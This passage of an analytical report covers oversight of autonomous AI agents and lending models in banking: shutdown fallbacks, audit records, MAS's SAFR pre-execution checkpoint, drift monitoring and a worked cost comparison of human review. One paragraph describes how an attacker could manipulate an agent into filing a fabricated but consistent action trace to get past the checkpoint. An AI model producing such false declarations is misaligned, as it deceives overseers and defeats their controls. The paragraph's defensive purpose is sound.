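*Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (Singh, 2026) cites a June 2026 review in which most of the American banks surveyed had no tested procedure for shutting down their generative AI. Singh is a consultant and doesn't name the review, so the claim needs checking before anyone relies on it.

If the agent is stopped, the bank still has to process incoming invoices. If the agent handled 1,200 a day and a clerk can handle 80, the bank needs 15 clerks to replace it. If only five remain, the backlog grows by 800 invoices a day. Those clerks may also be out of practice, which IMDA calls loss of tradecraft and treats as a risk to business continuity. A realistic test is to switch the agent off for a full working day every few months and measure how much work the staff complete.

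Keeping 15 clerks on standby would cancel most of the savings. A bank could keep fewer if it decided beforehand which invoices can wait and which suppliers it must pay that day. A lender can more easily stop accepting new applications for a while. A bank that processes customers' payments has no comparable option, so it needs more spare capacity.

### Records, complaints and a person who accepts the risk

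Without complete records, a firm can't tell whether an error came from the model, a data feed or a human approver. To test the records, someone who didn't work on the agent should pick ten past payments at random and use the records to reconstruct each one. Each reconstruction should include the data and model version the agent used, the rule that allowed the payment and the approver, if there was one. The tester should then compare the reconstructions with the payment system's own log, because AllPath's journal contained orders that the broker had never placed.

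Records should include near misses, such as a duplicate payment that a limit blocked. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests classifying incidents and near misses by their source, for example data, a tool, access rights or human oversight. If ten blocked duplicates have the same source, a bank could find a fault there before it loses any money.

Customers notice some errors that a firm's own checks miss. They need to be able to challenge a decision with someone who has the power to reverse it, even where the law doesn't require this. The firm can test the process by submitting a few complaints about planted errors and timing the corrections. It should also track how many real challenges succeed. If none of 500 succeed, staff may be repeating the model's answer.

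Finally, a named person should accept the residual risk (what remains after testing and controls). Otherwise the developers may assume that the risk team accepted it, while the risk team assumes that the business did. Besides signing, that person should be able to state the largest loss the limits allow and to withdraw the agent without asking permission. Their acceptance should expire after, say, a year, so that somebody has to review the evidence again.

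### Checking each action before it takes effect

A bank has to apply these conditions to thousands of actions a day. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published on 3 July 2026, proposes a way to do this. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

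SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Suppose the invoice agent decides to pay a supplier £12,000. It first declares the payment in a "governance envelope", a structured record of the intended action, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The envelope includes a trace of the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

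The system then confirms the agent's identity against a register before making any other check. Next, it compares the proposed payment with the bank's controls, which can come from bank policy, regulation, product rules or a customer's instructions. Some controls are fixed, such as an exposure limit. According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, others often involve a probability, such as an estimate of how good the evidence is.

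Each assessment has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the £12,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Deny | The system rejects it |
| Escalate | It waits for a person to decide |
| Observe | It goes ahead, but the system flags it for monitoring |
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead |

The outcome depends on whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A first payment to a new overseas account might go to a person for review, while the same amount to a landlord the customer has paid before goes through. "Observe" makes sense for a transfer the bank can recall but gives little protection for an instant payment.

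The white paper criticises the way firms refer decisions to people today. An escalation is often just an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline or audit record, as Boksic reports. SAFR keeps an audit log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. Each entry records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it. It also records the time taken at each stage, so an auditor could see that a person had approved a complicated payment in four seconds.

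A false declaration is a serious weakness. The white paper acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate an agent into producing an invented but consistent trace. Boksic recommends comparing the trace with an independent record of the agent's requests to other systems. His company sells such records, but the advice is sound for the same reason that auditors don't rely on a trader's own account of their trades.

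According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can either have its agents write the envelope or install a gateway that intercepts their outgoing requests. A gateway is probably harder to bypass, but the requests it intercepts may not include the agent's reasons.

SAFR is not regulatory guidance, does not set supervisory expectations and does not predict what either will contain (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Singh is therefore wrong to describe its checkpoints as supervisory expectations. MAS reports that companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and client engagement, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). That shows that firms can build such checkpoints, but not how many errors the checkpoints stop. Firms also set their own rules, so a bank could follow the whole procedure and still let nearly every payment execute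 automatically.

### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

While its three-year loans mature, a lender has to watch signals that arrive sooner, though each of them can also move for harmless reasons.

| Early signal | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' incomes shift downwards | The model is scoring people unlike those in its training data | A new advertising campaign |
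| The approval rate rises from 70% to 78% | A data feed has stopped reporting missed payments | Applicants have become safer |
| Underwriters override 1% of recommendations instead of 6% | They have stopped checking | The lender has fixed a fault in the model |
| Complaints about refusals double | The model is refusing good applicants | The refusal letter now explains how to complain |

Lenders often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index. They sort applicants into bands and add up, over all the bands,

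(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 20% of applicants used to have low incomes, 50% middle and 30% high, and the shares are now 35%, 45% and 20%. The population stability index for this change is about 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change, so this result calls for a review, but not an urgent one. The index doesn't measure whether the model's errors have increased, and it can stay at zero if applicants become more likely to default while their income mix stays the same.

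Override rates are useful only while people are still making decisions. A lender that moves to full automation loses this signal unless it keeps sending underwriters a random sample of cases. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and suggests monitoring response times as well as override rates. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% and the average review time falls from six minutes to 40 seconds, the underwriters have probably stopped checking. The lender can find out by planting errors in some cases and seeing whether the underwriters catch them.

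The first missed payments provide more direct evidence. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month, and 2% of borrowers normally miss one of their first three payments. A fault in the model then raises this to 3%. The lender could set its alert at various levels:

| Borrowers in a month's 1,000 loans who trigger an alert | False alarms while nothing has changed | Chance of an alert from each month's loans after the change | Average number of loans made between the change and the alert |
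|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | One every 9 months | 80% | 4,300 |
| 30 or more | One every 4 years | 53% | 4,900 |
| 35 or more | One every 63 years | 20% | 8,000 |

The last column includes the three months it takes for the first payments to fall due. Raising the trigger from 26 to 30 avoids most of the false alarms but allows about 650 more loans from a faulty model. Raising it again to 35 adds about 3,100 loans, which is hard to justify when false alarms are already rare.

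The best level depends on what an alert triggers. If it starts a two-day investigation, 26 is reasonable. If it returns every application to underwriters, the lender might wait for 30, or for two months in a row at 26 or more. The chance of two such months in a row is about 1.2% if nothing has changed and 63% after the fault. These figures assume that borrowers miss payments independently, but a rise in unemployment could trigger the alert even if the model is working as before, though the lender would still want to know.

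Some firms may act on a trigger automatically. Singh writes that the Singaporean bank DBS withdraws a model when any live measure breaches a preset threshold, then runs it again in a shadow environment. He gives no figures for how often this happens. Automatic withdrawal makes sense for fraud or payments, where a few hours' delay can be expensive, provided the fallback can take over just as quickly.

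As loans mature, the lender should compare the default rate for each month's loans with what the model predicted when it approved them. The lender should also check whether early missed payments identified the months whose loans turned out badly. If they didn't, the lender needs to replace the trigger, even if it has never gone off.

### When to reopen the decision

A firm should reconsider whether a model may act alone when the system or its use changes, most obviously when there is a new version of the model. A supplier may update a language model without changing its name, so the firm should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of any change. If the new version makes different decisions when rerun on past cases, it should return to shadow running or human approval. The same applies to a new data supplier, because two credit bureaus may record the same missed payment differently.

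IMDA recommends change management because small changes can have disproportionately large effects, particularly in complex systems. Small changes also add up, so ten updates that each alter 0.5% of decisions could together alter up to 5%, even though none looks important on its own. The firm should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one it fully tested.

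A lender can't test its model for a new market by replaying old cases, because its records contain few people like the new customers. If it starts lending to self-employed people, for example, the model should go back to advising underwriters on that group while still deciding the kinds of applications it has handled well. A sharp change in the economy or a new type of fraud can also make old cases a poor test, even if the lender has changed nothing.

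The bank should also reopen the decision when it gives an agent a new tool or a higher limit, even if the model stays the same, or when it loses something that made the original risk acceptable. For example, if the bank makes half of its clerks redundant a year after launch, the agent's error rate may not change, but the bank no longer has the fallback it tested.

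## A worked decision for a lending model

Suppose an American lender receives 100,000 applications a year for small personal loans, and 5% of the applicants would default. (All of this lender's figures are illustrative.) A false approval costs the lender $6,000 and a false refusal $400, so the cost formula gives a decision threshold of 400 / 6,400, or 6.25%. At that threshold, the model approves 1,500 (30%) of the applicants who would default and refuses 7,600 (8%) of those who would repay.

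The lender could let the model decide every case, or pay $25 a case for underwriters to review every recommendation. The lender estimates that full review would cut false approvals to 1,350 and false refusals to 6,650. A third option is to have underwriters decide only the 15,000 cases in which the model is least certain. The lender assumes that this would achieve 80% of the improvement from full review, preventing 120 false approvals instead of 150, and 760 false refusals instead of 950.

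| | Full autonomy | Review of every case | Review of 15,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,380 |
| Cost at $6,000 each | $9,000,000 | $8,100,000 | $8,280,000 |
| False refusals | 7,600 | 6,650 | 6,840 |
| Cost at $400 each | $3,040,000 | $2,660,000 | $2,736,000 |
| Cost of reviews at $25 each | $0 | $2,500,000 | $375,000 |
| Total | $12,040,000 | $13,260,000 | $11,391,000 |

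Full review makes the fewest errors but costs the most, because the underwriters' time costs $2.5 million and their corrections save only $1.28 million. Selective automation is the cheapest design. Each of its 15,000 reviews costs $25 and saves about $68, while reviewing the other 85,000 cases would save only about $3 each for the same fee.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, proves that when a firm starts with the cases most worth reviewing, each additional review saves less. But a firm can identify those cases only if its model is calibrated and the firm knows how often its reviewers err. This lender can only rank cases by the model's uncertainty, so the 80% figure is a guess.

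### How realistic the inputs are

A flat $6,000 loss would be wrong for many American lenders. In the first quarter of 2026, the average new personal loan was about $10,000 for prime borrowers but $2,260 for subprime ones, who took out 38% of new loans, according to TransUnion's *Q2 2026 Highlights Unsecured Personal Loans* (2026). A lender can't lose $6,000 of principal on a $2,260 loan. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* avoids this problem by making each loss proportional to the customer's credit line.

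If a false approval cost only $2,000 and the errors stayed the same, selective automation would still beat full autonomy, by $169,000 instead of $649,000. But the best threshold would rise to about 17%, and the lender would have to measure its errors again at that threshold.

The 5% default rate is harder to check. TransUnion reports that 3.81% of personal-loan borrowers were at least 60 days behind on payments in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers only people who got loans and counts those who were behind at one moment, whereas the lender needs the share of all applicants who would ever default. Weighted by balance, the figure was 1.95%, which suggests that the loans behind on payments tend to be smaller than average.

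Automating 85% of decisions wouldn't be unusual. Upstart is an American company whose models approve loans for banks and credit unions. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of those loans needed no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. But that figure covers only completed loans and doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

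### What would change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the last two rows, underwriters still prevent the same percentages of each error.

| What changes | Full autonomy | Review of every case | Review of 15,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $12.04m | $13.26m | $11.39m |
| Reviewers always accept the model's advice | $12.04m | $14.54m | $12.42m |
| The lender picks the 15,000 cases at random | $12.04m | $13.26m | $12.22m |
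| A review costs $75 | $12.04m | $18.26m | $12.14m |
| 7% of applicants would default | $15.58m | $16.44m | $14.65m |
| The model approves 37% of would-be defaulters | $14.14m | $15.15m | $13.32m |

A weaker model or a worse economy makes every design more expensive but leaves selective automation the cheapest. Full autonomy is cheapest only when human review is ineffective, badly targeted or too expensive. The lender would therefore learn more from testing its underwriters than from refining its estimate of the model's errors.

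Full review could beat full autonomy if the underwriters were much better at catching false approvals. If they still save $380,000 on false refusals, they would have to save another $2.12 million on false approvals, which means preventing 353 of the 1,500, or about 24%. The lender expects them to prevent 10%.

Evidence from real lenders gives little reason to expect 24%. Costello and colleagues found that extra discretion over a machine's credit limits reduced credit risk only for private firms with almost no public information. In the December 2025 version of their study of the Zhejiang lender, Chen and colleagues estimated that the officers reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount borrowed, but in the 2026 version they estimated a gain of 0.2%. *Second Opinions* is more encouraging about human review, but it doesn't show how many defaults reviewers could prevent.

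The average benefit of review may matter less than which loans officers review. In the 2025 version of the Zhejiang study, officers improved on the AI in 52% of loans, and the results varied widely. The lender's 15,000 reviews cover their cost if they capture at least 29% of the benefit of reviewing every loan. Reviewing 15,000 loans at random would capture about 15%, so the lender's selection has to be roughly twice as good as chance.

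That seems achievable if, as the researcher Tian Lu told ASU News, the gains from human review come from a small number of cases. But those may not be the cases where the model is uncertain. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters did worst compared with the machine on risky, complex loans, and a rule based on uncertainty is likely to send them those loans. The lender could instead refer applicants whose files are missing information an underwriter can get, such as why their income fell in March.

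The $25 review fee may also be too low. Officers in Zhejiang each approved an average of 792 loans a year, after half-hour meetings. At that pace, 15,000 reviews would need 19 officers, and the fee would pay each of them less than $20,000 a year. The Zhejiang officers also refused an unknown number of applications, so they reviewed more than 792 a year, and the lender might need fewer than 19 officers. But full autonomy becomes cheaper if a review costs more than about $68, and thorough interviews by American staff could cost more than that.

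Reviewers who always accept the model's advice are an extreme case, but milder deference is common. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the paperwork for court rulings against debtors who hadn't responded. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people who saw it tended to be slightly less accurate than people working without it.

### The short record behind the 30%

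The lender estimates that the model approves 30% of would-be defaulters because it would have approved 60 of 200 matured defaults. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 37%, so full autonomy could cost from about $10.2 million to $14.1 million. That range is six times as wide as the $649,000 difference between full autonomy and selective automation. Because a worse model makes every design more expensive, the lender can choose between designs without narrowing the range, but it also has to decide whether it can afford the top of the range.

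A record this small is realistic. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 credit applications and saw 169 defaults. Lenders often use statistical methods called reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. According to the paper, this bank's data can't determine the correction such a method is supposed to make.

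The larger American records have the same gap, since Lending Club refused 337,277, or 86%, of the 390,644 applications in its 2012 data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) points out that the accepted and refused files also record some facts differently. The loan amount is the sum requested for a refused applicant, but for a borrower it may be a smaller sum that the company agreed to lend. A model trained on both files could treat this inconsistency in the records as a real difference between applicants.

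The 8% rate of false refusals may be even less certain than the 30% rate of false approvals, because the lender measured it only on people it had already chosen to lend to. Each extra percentage point of false refusals costs $380,000 a year, compared with $300,000 for false approvals, because good applicants outnumber defaulters by 19 to one. If the true rate of false refusals were 12%, full autonomy would cost $13.56 million.

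### One bad night

These totals exclude losses from a fraud ring finding a set of answers that the model always approves. If 500 fraudulent applications go through overnight before staff arrive, the lender loses $3.0 million, about a quarter of what full autonomy costs in an ordinary year.

Fraudsters have already automated parts of this work. American prosecutors have charged five people in an investigation of fraudsters who allegedly used stolen identities and AI to apply for student loans, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Ghost Students' using AI to apply for student loans with stolen identities*. Estimates put the government's losses from such fraud at over $200 million. This shows that bulk applications are feasible, but because the fraud went on for years, it doesn't indicate how likely heavy losses in a single night are.

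The lender can limit the loss from the attack to $1.8 million by capping automatic approvals at 300 a day. If the model acts alone, it approves about 88,900 applications a year, or 244 on an ordinary day, so the cap leaves some room for busy days. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period, because if it reset at midnight, the fraudsters could get all 500 applications through by splitting them between two dates. The lender also has to check how its applications are spread over the year. If they arrived only on 250 working days, the model would approve an average of 356 a day, and the cap would delay honest customers on an ordinary day.

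Full review costs $1.87 million a year more than selective automation. Even if underwriters stopped every attack, full review would be worth the extra money only if the lender expected more than one attack a year.

A cap can't stop a fraud spread across many lenders. Lenders can take about 30 days to report new loans to each other, according to Jalopnik's *Bust-Out Fraud Can Get Anyone With Great Credit A New Car Collection*. One man borrowed more than $700,000 for at least 14 vehicles. Each lender would have seen only a few ordinary-looking applications from him, so they would probably have passed both a daily cap and an underwriter's review.

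### The decision and its conditions

On these figures, the lender should choose selective automation. Underwriters decide the 15,000 referred cases, the model decides the rest, and anything above the daily cap waits for an underwriter. The $11.39 million total depends on the 30% being exactly right, so the board should be prepared for errors and reviews to cost $13.3 million in a year, plus $1.8 million for one attack.

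| Before launch | Finding that would change the decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| On old loans with known outcomes, underwriters save more than $25 per referred case | They save less than $25 on live cases | Let the model decide those cases too, or refer different ones |
| Underwriters catch at least 70% of planted errors | The catch rate falls and stays low after retraining | Stop counting review as a control |
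| A copy of the live system holds the 301st approval in 24 hours | The live system exceeds the cap | Suspend automatic approvals |
| The board accepts the cost if the model approves 37% of would-be defaulters | More than 1.9% of approved loans default | Return approvals to underwriters while the lender investigates |
| Every automatic refusal comes with its actual reasons | Staff can't trace a refusal to the factors behind it | Suspend automatic refusals |
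| The lender has compared referrals and overrides by customer group | Underwriters turn down more of one group without preventing more defaults | Remove their power to refuse applicants whom the model would approve |

The 1.9% trigger comes from the same arithmetic. The expected default rate on approved loans is about 1.5% under this design, and it would be about 1.9% if the model approved 37% of would-be defaulters. A recession could also push the rate that high, so the lender has to find the cause before blaming the model.

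The comparison by group matters because the underwriters will see mostly uncertain cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that people who override a model's uncertain approvals can leave protected groups worse off than the model would have alone. It also argues that lenders shouldn't expect overrides of denials to make up for this.

To check the model's refusals, the lender could approve 500 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse at a predicted default risk of about 8%. At that risk, each loan loses an average of $112 (8% of $6,000 minus 92% of $400), so the test costs about $56,000. If clearly fewer than 6.25% of them default, the model is overstating risk near the threshold and the lender should recalibrate it.

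The lender should also have underwriters review a random sample of the cases the model decides alone. If their review saves more than $25 per case on some type of application, the lender should refer more applications of that type to them. Full review would become the best design only if it saved more than $25 per case on average across all 85,000 cases. The lender currently expects it to save $3 per case.

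### A $5 million transfer instead of a small loan

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let a model release an irreversible $5 million transfer. The model estimates the chance of fraud at 1 in 10,000, so releasing the transfer has an expected loss of $500. If an approver would catch 60% of such frauds, a $25 review prevents an average loss of $300.

At these figures, a check is worth its cost whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 120,000. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 360,000 fraud-free transfers of this kind to show with 95% confidence that checks weren't worth their cost. Few banks could collect such a record before the model or the fraudsters' methods changed. For a $6,000 loss and the same catch rate, the threshold would be about 1 in 144.

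The daily cap doesn't help here either, because one wrong transfer costs as much as 833 false approvals. But reviewers have an easier job than the loan underwriters, because they can call the customer on a known number and confirm the payee.

As with the instant transfers in the first section, the bank should let the model stop these transfers on its own but require a person to release them. If the lender's underwriters accept everything the model recommends, the lender saves money by removing them. But a bank whose approvers do the same has to add a control that doesn't depend on their attention, such as a payment system that won't send the money until the customer has confirmed the account through a second channel.
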